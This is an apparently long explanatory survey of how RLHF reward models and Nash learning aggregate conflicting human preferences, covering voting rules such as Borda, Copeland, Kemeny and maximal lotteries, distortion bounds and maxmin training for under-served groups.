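If several annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, Copeland's rule replaces Borda. Every pooled preference above 50% becomes 100%, and every one below 50% becomes 0%. A response's average win rate is then the share of other responses that it beats by majority, and Copeland's rule ranks responses by this share.

In the fasting case, A beats B and C, B beats C, and C beats neither. Their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the fit now ranks A > B > C. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because no other response can score 1. If the majorities contain no cycle, the fit's ranking agrees with every majority.

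The drawback is that the reward model treats the 55–45 split between A and B as unanimous, and without a penalty on large rewards, the gap between their rewards would grow without limit. The policy then cannot preserve the split, even at τ = 1.

Xiao and colleagues use the same fact to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite breaking many conditions of voting theory. With at most one label per comparison, every preference in the data is 0% or 100%. They show that under this assumption, the reward model ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one. Raising the reward of a response that wins all its comparisons always lowers the loss, so that response ends up above all others.

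The assumption matches how developers often collect data, but the Condorcet winner in this result is the winner among the labels, not in the population. In the fasting case, suppose one randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. The possible outcomes are:

- A wins both its comparisons: 30%
- B wins both: 36%
- C wins both: 9%
- the three labels form a cycle: 25%

A is the population's Condorcet winner, but B is more likely to win among the labels. When the majority of 101 annotators decides each pair, A wins both comparisons about 71% of the time, and with 1,001 annotators it almost always does. So Xiao and colleagues' result is a good reason to use majority voting with many annotators, but with one label per pair the reward model may reflect only who happened to label which pair.

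In practice, a reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand users ask about fasting in slightly different words, and one annotator labels each pair for each prompt, a model that treats the prompts alike is in effect trained on a 55–45 split between A and B. Its best fit follows the Borda score again.

### How reward models can lose unanimity

When the reward for each response can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry fit at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers response A to response B, each person ranks A at least one place higher, so A has the higher Borda score.

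Real reward models don't have this freedom, because they compute all rewards from shared parameters. The shared parameters let them score responses that nobody has judged. The simplest case is a linear reward, a weighted sum of fixed model features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that fitting a linear reward can violate unanimity, even when every annotator's own preferences are linear and the developer has everyone's complete ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses.

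Their construction has three responses and a close copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that one copy is enough. The following example uses this simplification and two invented features, directness and detail. Two thirds of annotators give directness a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 2. The other third give directness a weight of −1 and detail a weight of 0.

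| Response | Directness | Detail | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M′ | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

The first group ranks K > L > M′ > M, and the second ranks M′ > M > L > K. Everyone prefers M′ to M because M′ is slightly more detailed and slightly less direct. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.33 for directness and 0.21 for detail, so the reward model ranks M above M′.

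The majority gives detail twice the weight of directness, but the comparisons record only which response each annotator chose, not why. K, L and M all differ in directness, but only M differs from the other two in detail, so fitting these large differences requires more weight on directness than on detail. M and M′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds only 0.0006 to the loss for that comparison, too little to change the weights. The fitted reward also contradicts the majority's ranking, which a linear reward could have matched exactly.

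Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. When annotators disagree, a large reward gap increases the loss for whoever holds the opposite view. The fit therefore puts its limited total weight on the directions that reduce the loss most, which are those that many comparisons share or where the responses are far apart, so a unanimous preference in a rare direction can get little weight.

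More flexible rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, under some finite limit on parameter size.

These theorems prove that failures can occur, but not that they are common or large. In the example, the reward gap is so small that at τ = 0.1 it raises the probability of M relative to M′ by only about 1%. The proofs for linear and polynomial rewards also rely on two nearly identical responses. Developers often train the features along with the final weights, and Halpern and colleagues note that the linear model omits this.

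Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when a few written principles replace a crowd of annotators. A large crowd rarely agrees completely, but one response can easily be worse than another on every principle, for example by being both less helpful and more toxic. A reward model that prefers the worse response would violate both principles.

### Why majority labels aren't enough

Ge and colleagues also considered penalising a linear reward only when it disagrees with a majority. This rule follows the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. But they proved that no rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority vote and must return a linear reward.

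The proof uses nine responses, four features and five annotators. Eight of the responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth has a value of 1/5 on all four features, and a majority of annotators prefer it to each of the other responses. No linear reward can rank the ninth response first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is less than the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight.

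The rule must therefore put some other response above the majority's favourite. For each response it might choose, Ge and colleagues found a set of five rankings, one per annotator, that produces the same majorities but in which every annotator prefers the favourite to that response. The rule can't distinguish these sets, so whichever response it chooses, it violates unanimity in one of them.

Their solution adds the missing information. It builds the ranking from the top down. For each position, it chooses the response with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward can place there without contradicting any unanimous preference. The result follows the majority ranking when a linear reward can express it, and a response that most annotators rank first also comes first. The procedure has to solve a series of small linear programs over a fixed list of responses, so it doesn't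 fit easily into ordinary training.

### Change the comparisons or allow exceptions

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and study the comparisons instead. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between the two responses in each pair all have the same length and point equally often in every direction.

If every annotator prefers one response to another, a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss also scores it higher. The reason is similar to why a single comparison per person can reveal the average annotator. Each annotator's answers pull the fitted weights towards that annotator's own weights, scaled to length 1, so the fitted weights point along the average of these scaled weights. A response that scores higher under every annotator's weights also scores higher under their average.

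In the example with K, L and M, this average is −0.04 for directness and 0.60 for detail. M′ now ranks above M, as everyone wants. But L also ranks above K, although two thirds of annotators prefer K. Hollender and Kraiczy likewise found that majority consistency can still fail under these ideal conditions.

Language models don't produce responses that differ equally in all directions, so developers could only approximate the condition. They could select more pairs of responses that differ in rare directions, or give such pairs more weight in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy recommend studying both approaches, but their theorem assumes ideal data, so it doesn't guarantee unanimity when the data only approximate the condition.

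*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the comparisons as given and allows exceptions to the linear formula by adding a correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward. Suppose three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can only rank them in that order or its reverse. Adding slack of 1.001 to the middle response puts it first.

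Their first method finds the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and, as far as possible, every majority preference. Where majority preferences form cycles, it drops enough of them to break the cycles, but it never drops a unanimous preference. If there is a Condorcet winner, the result always ranks it first.

However, slack exists only for responses in the training data, so a deployed reward model has to score new ones with the linear part alone. A second method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, with a weight the developer chooses. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of real preferences, the linear part had 16.12% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit. This helps, but most of the violations remained, so the guarantee for the training responses doesn't carry over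 to the reward that developers would use.

Nasipuri and colleagues also note an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof. The proof gives the majority a weight of 1 on both features, which would reverse the majority's preference in the pair on which everyone is supposed to agree. Making the second weight larger fixes this, and the theorem still holds.

### Choose a loss for its voting rule

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) starts from a voting rule and designs a loss to match it. One of the rules it covers is Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. In the fasting case, if 100 annotators each judge all three pairs, the ranking A > B > C contradicts 45 + 45 + 20 = 110 judgments. The Borda ranking B > A > C contradicts 120, so Kemeny's rule puts A first.

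Counting contradictions gives training nothing to follow, because the count jumps when two responses change places and is flat everywhere else. An and colleagues smooth it. For a comparison where the annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻, their loss is

σ(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / t).

With a small t, this loss is close to 0 when the reward model ranks a pair the same way as the annotator and close to 1 when it ranks the pair the opposite way. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing as a disagreement gets larger, but this loss levels off, so every disagreement adds about the same amount to the total.

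A second loss, meant to reproduce Copeland's rule, also levels off for large gaps and includes a penalty that keeps rewards finite. But the theorems about it cover only a single pair or an already fixed reward model. When the loss is summed over all pairs and the smoothing and penalty shrink to zero, the best ranking is again the one with the fewest contradictions, which is Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's. The two rules agree when there are no cycles, but majority labels are the better choice for a developer who specifically wants Copeland's rule.

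An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine options, fitting a separate reward to each option. The Kemeny loss came much closer to Kemeny's ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. The Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable, but was sensitive to near-ties. The tests used no language model, and the options shared no features.

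Two problems could appear in a full-sized reward model. First, the Kemeny loss barely corrects a pair that the model ranks confidently but wrongly, so training could struggle to recover from a bad starting point. At t = 0.1, when the wrong response scores 1 higher, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is about 0.0005, compared with 0.73 for the Bradley-Terry loss. Second, unanimity could fail. An and colleagues list the linear version of Kemeny's rule as satisfying unanimity, but Ge and colleagues found that the rule can violate it when only linear rewards are available.

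### Near-duplicate responses

All these methods depend on which responses the model generated for annotators to compare. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and with Borda scoring the number of wordings can decide the winner. An earlier example added a clumsier copy of A that everyone ranked just below it, but the effect can occur even when nobody prefers one version to another.

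Suppose the model produces several paraphrases of A, and annotators are indifferent between them. Each version of A ties with the others and beats B and C by 55 to 45. With four versions, each has the same Borda score as B. With five, each scores higher than B, because most of B's opponents are now versions of A, the only response that beats it.

Halpern and colleagues argue that when the developer adds a response very similar to an existing one, a robust method should give the two nearly the same reward and hardly change the rewards of the existing responses. Removing exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

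A solution by Procaccia and others gives less weight to responses that crowd together. It places each response at a point in a space where distance measures dissimilarity. A response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response. The Bradley-Terry loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and a small penalty keeps rewards from growing too large. In the fasting case, if A, B and C originally have equal shares, the five versions of A now divide A's third between them, and B returns to first place.

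The method is provably robust in the required way if people's preferences change gradually as responses change. That assumption is reasonable for paraphrases, but it depends on how the distance between responses is measured. "Healthy adults can safely do this for three days" and "healthy adults can't safely do this for three days" differ by only a few characters, so a measure based on wording would treat them as near-duplicates. The developer no longer has to find every duplicate, but still has to decide which differences between responses matter.

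## Let pairwise majorities decide without a ranking

When majority preferences form a cycle, any method that gives each response a single score must overrule a majority. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does not use such scores. The developer trains a preference model to predict p(y, y′), the pooled preference for response y over response y′, and then trains the policy directly on those predictions.

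### A game between two policies

Imagine that two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt. Each produces one response, and a randomly chosen annotator says which is better. The chance that π wins is

P(π beats π′) = sum over y and y′ of π(y) · π′(y′) · p(y, y′),

where a response compared with itself counts as a tie, so p(y, y) = ½. Nash learning picks the policy π that does best against its most dangerous opponent, so it maximises the minimum of this probability over all π′.

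The game is zero-sum, because one policy's gain is the other's loss. Both sides have the same options, so neither can guarantee itself more than a 50% win rate, and a solution wins at least 50% of the time on average against every opponent. Two such policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing on its own. If the list of possible responses is short, developers can find a solution by linear programming. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers use self-play, in which the policy trains against its own responses.

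Voting theorists had studied this solution as the *maximal lottery*. The margin of y over y′ is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer y′. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses whose average margin against any other distribution is never negative. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that Nash learning produces a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random. Halpern and colleagues add that the match is exact for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty.

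In the fasting case, the policy produces A every time. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, a margin of 0.10, so a policy that always produces A never loses on average and beats any policy that sometimes produces B or C.

The symmetric cycle works like rock, paper, scissors. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Suppose the policy produces the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always produces A, it wins with C and loses with B, so it needs c ≥ b to avoid losing on average. Against one that always produces B it needs a ≥ c, and against one that always produces C it needs b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one third.

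In a three-way cycle, the policy produces each response with probability proportional to the margin between the *other two*, so unequal majorities give unequal probabilities. In the earlier example with 23 voters, X beat Y by 12 to 11, Y beat Z by 13 to 10 and Z beat X by 15 to 8, so the margins are 1, 3 and 7 votes.

| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability | Share of first choices |
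|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 27% | 35% |
| Y | 7 | 64% | 39% |
| Z | 1 | 9% | 26% |

### What a lottery gains

Instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Borda count each put a different option first in that example. Whichever rule the developer picks, a majority would prefer another option to its winner. No alternative beats the lottery on average, so the developer doesn't have to choose which majority to overrule.

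Exact duplicates also do no harm. If the model produces five identical copies of A in the symmetric cycle, the copies split A's one-third probability, and B and C keep a third each. In the fasting case, five versions of A changed the Borda winner from B to A, but the maximal lottery produces A with or without the extra versions.

Unanimity, which linear rewards did not guarantee, also holds if the preference model is accurate. Suppose everyone prefers M′ to M. Anyone who prefers M to some third response then also prefers M′ to it, so M′ does at least as well as M against every response. A policy that sometimes produced M would lose to a policy that produced M′ in its place but was otherwise the same, so it can't be a solution.

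Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the approach on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They prompted it to name a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. For each simulated population, they drew 2,048 comparisons and trained one copy of the model by ordinary RLHF and another by a form of self-play.

| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue > red > green, 40% red > green > blue | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
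| The same people, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | One colour every time (green in the run shown) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first result reflects the Borda effect, because red's average win rate is 70% and blue's is 60%. The experiment confirms that the training algorithms behave as the theory predicts for one-word answers and synthetic preferences. It doesn't test whether a preference model can learn real people's views of long answers well enough for the theory to apply.

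The researchers conclude from the first two populations that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. But their example has a majority winner, and when majority preferences form a cycle, maximal lotteries violate independence in its ordinary sense. If A and B were the only options, the policy would always choose A, since two thirds prefer it. Adding C makes the policy produce A and B equally often, although nobody's preference between them has changed. The theorem that the researchers cite, by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, uses a version of independence for preferences between lotteries, and it avoids Arrow's impossibility by not requiring collective preferences to be transitive.

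### The KL penalty can change the winner

In practice, developers add a KL penalty here as well, to keep both policies close to the reference model. At the equilibrium, the probability of each response is then proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(P(y beats π)/τ),

where P(y beats π) is the chance that y wins against a response from the policy itself. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, the fasting case gives these results:

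| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

With a strong penalty, B is slightly ahead. The opponent has to stay close to the reference model, so it often produces C, and B beats C by much more than A does. A response needs a high Borda score to do well against such an opponent. The Condorcet winner moves ahead only as the penalty weakens.

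### How much average benefit a procedure can lose

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a procedure that relies on them can settle on a response that does people little good on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large this loss can be. In their model, each person values every response at some number u between 0 and 1, and chooses y over y′ with probability

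σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))).

The number η measures how sharp people's choices are. When it is near 0 they choose almost at random, and when it is large they nearly always choose the response they value more. (The researchers write β for η.)

A procedure's *distortion* is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the procedure's policy achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half the best possible average.

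For Nash learning, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about η/2 when η is large. If each person makes one comparison, no procedure can guarantee anything better for every length of list. The Borda rule, which RLHF follows when there is no KL penalty, has a distortion of at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the figure for Nash learning.

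| Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | η | Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantee for Nash learning comes from the equilibrium. Its policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including the policy with the highest average value. For any two values u and v between 0 and 1,

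σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η · (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

Let u be the value of the Nash policy's response and v the value of the best policy's response. The left side of the inequality is at least zero when averaged over people and responses, so the Nash policy's average value is at least 4ℓ times the best policy's. At η = 4.6, 4ℓ is 0.43, and its inverse is the 2.34 in the table. A Borda winner only has to do well against the average response, so the proof for Borda has to apply the inequality twice and loses the same factor each time.

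An example shows why no procedure can do better. Suppose 10% of people value response D at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 90% value D at 0 and every other response at 0.048. When D is compared with another response at η = 4.6, the minority chooses D 99% of the time and the majority chooses the other response about 55% of the time. These effects cancel, so the pooled preference between any two responses is exactly 50%. D has an average value of 0.10 and each of the others only 0.043, but the comparisons don't distinguish D from the rest. A procedure can therefore only guess, and with many responses it will almost always miss D.

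With two or more comparisons per person, a procedure might be able to identify D from the pattern of individual answers. Gölz and colleagues showed that the limit still applies to every rule that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when that response loses all its majority votes. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such rules.

A limit on KL divergence widens the gap between the methods. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy within the same distance of the reference model, while RLHF's worst-case performance can get exponentially worse as η increases. In the example proving this, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other responses wrongly, and the policy can choose only between those two. The example requires annotators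 to see responses very different from those the reference model usually writes. The researchers leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators see responses that match the reference model's usual output.

These results assume that people's values lie on a common scale, that everyone's choices respond equally strongly to differences in value, and that the pooled preferences are accurate. They describe worst cases, so Borda can still give a higher average value than Nash learning in a particular population.

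The guarantee disappears as η grows. In the fasting case, annotators always follow their rankings, so no finite η describes them. Group 1 might value A at 0.02 and B at 0.01, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at about 1. Nash learning would still produce A every time, even though B would be worth roughly 40 times as much as A on average.

### A majority still takes everything

If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, A is the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the policy never produces B. Kim and colleagues proved that always producing the Condorcet winner conflicts with proportionality in this way.

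Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They proved that its policy mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner and that, when no pair is tied, any mixture contains at least three responses. They also showed that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the list of responses grows. With three annotators, the chance of one falls roughly as 1/√n for n responses, under the same model they used for cycles. But here too the number of annotators stays fixed while the list grows, and 86% of the real elections described earlier had a Condorcet winner.

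Even when the policy mixes responses, it can completely exclude the one that a large minority ranks first. Suppose 40% of people rank D first and 60% rank it last, and each group splits equally among the three rankings in the symmetric cycle of A, B and C. D then has twice as many first choices as any other response. But it loses to each of them by 60 to 40, so the policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each and never produces D.

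In this example, A, B and C form the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a different payoff would change which responses survive. It replaces the pooled preference p in the game with a function Ψ(p) and assumes that no pair is tied.

They proved that the game always produces the Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when a tie has a higher payoff than losing a majority vote and no higher a payoff than winning one. For payoffs that are continuous at ½, the policy always stays inside the Smith set exactly when Ψ(p) and Ψ(1 − p) also average to the payoff for a tie. Both p itself and the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) meet these conditions.

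An inaccurate preference model has the same effect as a changed payoff, so the theorem also shows which errors matter. The Condorcet winner still wins if the model predicts 90% where the truth is 60%, as long as the model puts every pair on the correct side of 50% and treats identical responses as tied. Keeping the result in the Smith set also requires the model's predictions for the two orders of a pair to add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. A developer can enforce it by running the model on both orders and averaging the two probabilities it gives for the same response.

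The same researchers asked whether any payoff could achieve what they call preference matching, where the policy matches a target that reflects the full spread of preferences. They report that no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a single equilibrium equal to such a target, even if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A developer who wants 49% support to produce a corresponding share of the output therefore needs a different kind of procedure.

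### More support can lower a response's probability

Maximal lotteries can make a response appear less often after someone moves it up their ranking. This violates monotonicity, a property most people would expect to hold. In the example with 23 voters, if one of the two people who rank Z > Y > X moves Y to the top, Y beats Z by 14 to 9 instead of 13 to 10, and the other two majorities stay the same. Y's probability then falls from 64% to 54%, and X's rises from 27% to 38%.

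This happens because X loses heavily to Z, and the policy includes Y, which beats Z, to offset that loss. When Y beats Z by more, a smaller share of Y is enough. Someone who understood this could increase Y's share by ranking it lower, and a developer would struggle to explain to annotators why supporting Y had reduced its share.

Near-duplicates can do more harm than exact copies. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding one can change the lottery, however similar it is to the original. In the fasting case, suppose the model also produces a paraphrase of A that 51% of people prefer to A and that does just as well against B and C. The paraphrase takes all of A's probability, but users hardly notice because the answer's substance is the same.

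The effect is more serious when two different answers are almost tied. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the policy always produces A. Someone then adds a paraphrase of A, called A′. If 50.1% prefer A′ to A and 50.1% prefer B to A′, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to one third.

### The average can hide a badly served group

The distortion guarantee covers the average over the whole population but not the groups within it, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, learned a lottery over the coffees, and used other people's ratings to measure how well the lottery served six overlapping groups, including some defined by age, gender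 and coffee expertise.

For each group, they divided the average rating under the group's own best lottery by its average rating under the learned lottery. In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 for Nash learning, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees equally often, without any learning. Nash learning raised the average rating for the population but lowered it for several groups.

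Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that gives different lotteries to users in different groups and learns all the lotteries together, so that no fixed lottery has much of an advantage within any group. It reduced the worst-group ratio to 1.08. In a second test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The ratio was 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method. Choosing an answer at random gave a ratio of 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

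Both tests are exploratory. The researchers selected some groups because their preferences differed from the average, and they learned probabilities for a handful of options without training a language model. Their method also requires the user's group memberships for every answer, so it can't help a developer who must give everyone the same policy.

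## Protect the group that is worst served

Brodkey and colleagues gave each group its own lottery, which helped the groups that Nash learning served badly. A developer who needs one policy for everyone can instead follow the maxmin rule and choose the policy whose worst-served group does best.

Maxmin needs a number for how well each group fares. In the fasting case, we can score a response 2 for a group that ranks it first, 1 if the group ranks it second and 0 if the group ranks it last.

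| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A policy that always produces B gives every group a score of at least 1. No lottery can do better, because the scores of groups 1 and 3 add up to 2 for every response. Their average scores under any policy also add up to 2, so at least one of the two groups averages 1 or less.

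### Find the groups, then train for the lowest

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this rule into a training method for language models. It doesn't require the developer to know the groups in advance. It finds them by expectation-maximisation, a standard way of sorting data into hidden categories:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
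2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its assigned annotators, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose a member of group 2 judges all three pairs in the fasting case, and the reward models for groups 2 and 3 each assign a 90% probability to each choice their own group makes. Under group 2's model, the joint probability of this annotator's answers is 0.9³, or 0.73. Under group 3's model, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.08, because group 3 makes the opposite choice between B and C. The annotator is therefore assigned to group 2. Someone who judged only A against B would fit both models equally well, because both groups prefer B. The sorting therefore needs annotator identifiers and several comparisons from each person, as identifying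 annotator types generally does.

The second stage trains the policy to maximise

(lowest group's average reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty. If a different group becomes the lowest, the next update raises that group's reward instead.

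The guarantee covers only the groups that the first stage finds. If the developer asks for two groups in the fasting case, groups 2 and 3 will probably end up together, since both rank A last. The merged group's members give A an average score of 0, B 1.56 and C 1.44. The maxmin policy for these two groups produces A 22% of the time and B 78%. Group 3 then averages 0.78, less than the 1 it would have averaged with three groups.

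### What the lower bound rules out

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved what they call an impossibility result about fitting one reward to everyone. They measure the distance between two groups by total variation, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the fractions of each group that prefer the first. With two groups, let ε be this distance and w a group's share of the data. Rewards are weighted sums of model features, and D is the greatest length a feature vector can have. The weights of the pooled reward then differ from the group's own weights by at least

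ε(1 − w) / (4D).

For example, if 90% of a minority but only 30% of the majority prefer a response, ε is 0.6. A minority with 20% of the data then has an error of at least 0.12/D, and the majority has an error of at least 0.03/D. With more than two groups, ε is how much farther a group is from some other group than every remaining group is. It can be zero, as it is for groups 2 and 3 on the choice between A and B. They are equally far from group 1, so the theorem gives no bound for either.

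A second bound, on the policy, says that a group loses at least a constant times ε(1 − w)/(τ²D²) in reward, after the KL penalty, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The published proof sketch squares the error in the reward, so it seems to support only a weaker bound, with ε(1 − w) squared. The proof also assumes that one reward can reproduce the pooled preferences exactly, which the loop test ruled out for the fasting case.

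Unlike Arrow's theorem, which covers every rule that meets certain conditions, this result covers a single procedure. It shows that an average of different preferences differs from each of them, which is a good reason to expect small and distinctive groups to do badly under pooled training. It doesn't show that maxmin does better, because any single policy must leave some group short of its ideal when ideals differ. For example, no policy can always give group 1 response A and group 3 response C.

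### The experiments of 2024

The first test of maxmin training used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority that supplied 80% of the preference data wanted positive reviews, and a minority that supplied 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while maxmin training produced short, positive ones. These two wishes hardly conflict, so the test shows that training on a single reward can neglect a minority even when satisfying it would barely affect the majority.

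The second test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different tastes. Expectation-maximisation assigned all of them to the correct group by the fourth round. The researchers then compared maxmin training with single rewards trained on increasingly lopsided data. In the results for one of their three datasets, accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with a group's choices, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

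| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maxmin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The table is good evidence that lopsided data harms the smaller group. Even at 2:1, the single reward predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. The evidence for maxmin is weaker. The maxmin model appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so it should be compared with the 1:1 row. Against that row, maxmin raised the second group's win rate from 52% to 60%. In the other two datasets, the gains were from 54.0% to 56.0% and from 52.6% to 55.6%. With only 50 test prompts, chance could easily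 produce differences of this size.

Later work offers more support for the claim that averaging under-serves minority groups than for maxmin training as the solution. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found this problem when preferences are averaged during reward learning, but it again used controlled data and leaves tests on production data to future research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that maxmin training and similar methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that some of the links to social choice are not yet settled practice.

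### When the worst-served group has few annotators

The groups that maxmin should protect often have the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with minorities of 1% to 20%. The smaller the minority, the worse it scored under maxmin training, and it needed a share of about 20% to come close to the majority's score.

The cause is that each group has a separate reward model, whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group alone. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has roughly ten times the error of one trained on the full set. Maxmin training may correctly prioritise this group but then maximise a reward that doesn't match its members' preferences.

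Mukherjee and colleagues' solution is to describe every group's reward as a mixture of a few shared traits. They learn the traits from everyone's comparisons, so a group's own comparisons only have to determine its mixture. Their stated error bound depends on the total number of comparisons, however few come from the group. The bound can't hold for very small groups, because the mixture of a group with no annotators would be unknown.

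They tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted brevity, while the minority mainly wanted the model to ask guiding questions. Under a policy trained on the true rewards, the minority's average reward was 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews, maxmin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, maxmin | Mathematics, shared traits |
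|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own. Maxmin's score in mathematics was higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

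Collecting more data from small groups would address the problem directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget for human feedback among different kinds of people, given explicit priorities about whose welfare matters most.

### Between the average and the minimum

Maxmin is one of many welfare functions, which combine the groups' scores into a single number to maximise. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for them with two users. One policy gives the first user 10 and the second 0, while another gives both 4. The first policy has the higher average, even though it gives the second user nothing.

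Four welfare functions cover most of the range:

- The *average* adds up the scores and divides by their number.
- The *Nash product* multiplies the scores. Taking the nth root for n groups gives their geometric mean.
- The *generalised Gini* function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so that the lowest score counts most.
- The *minimum* counts only the lowest score, and maximising it is the maxmin rule.

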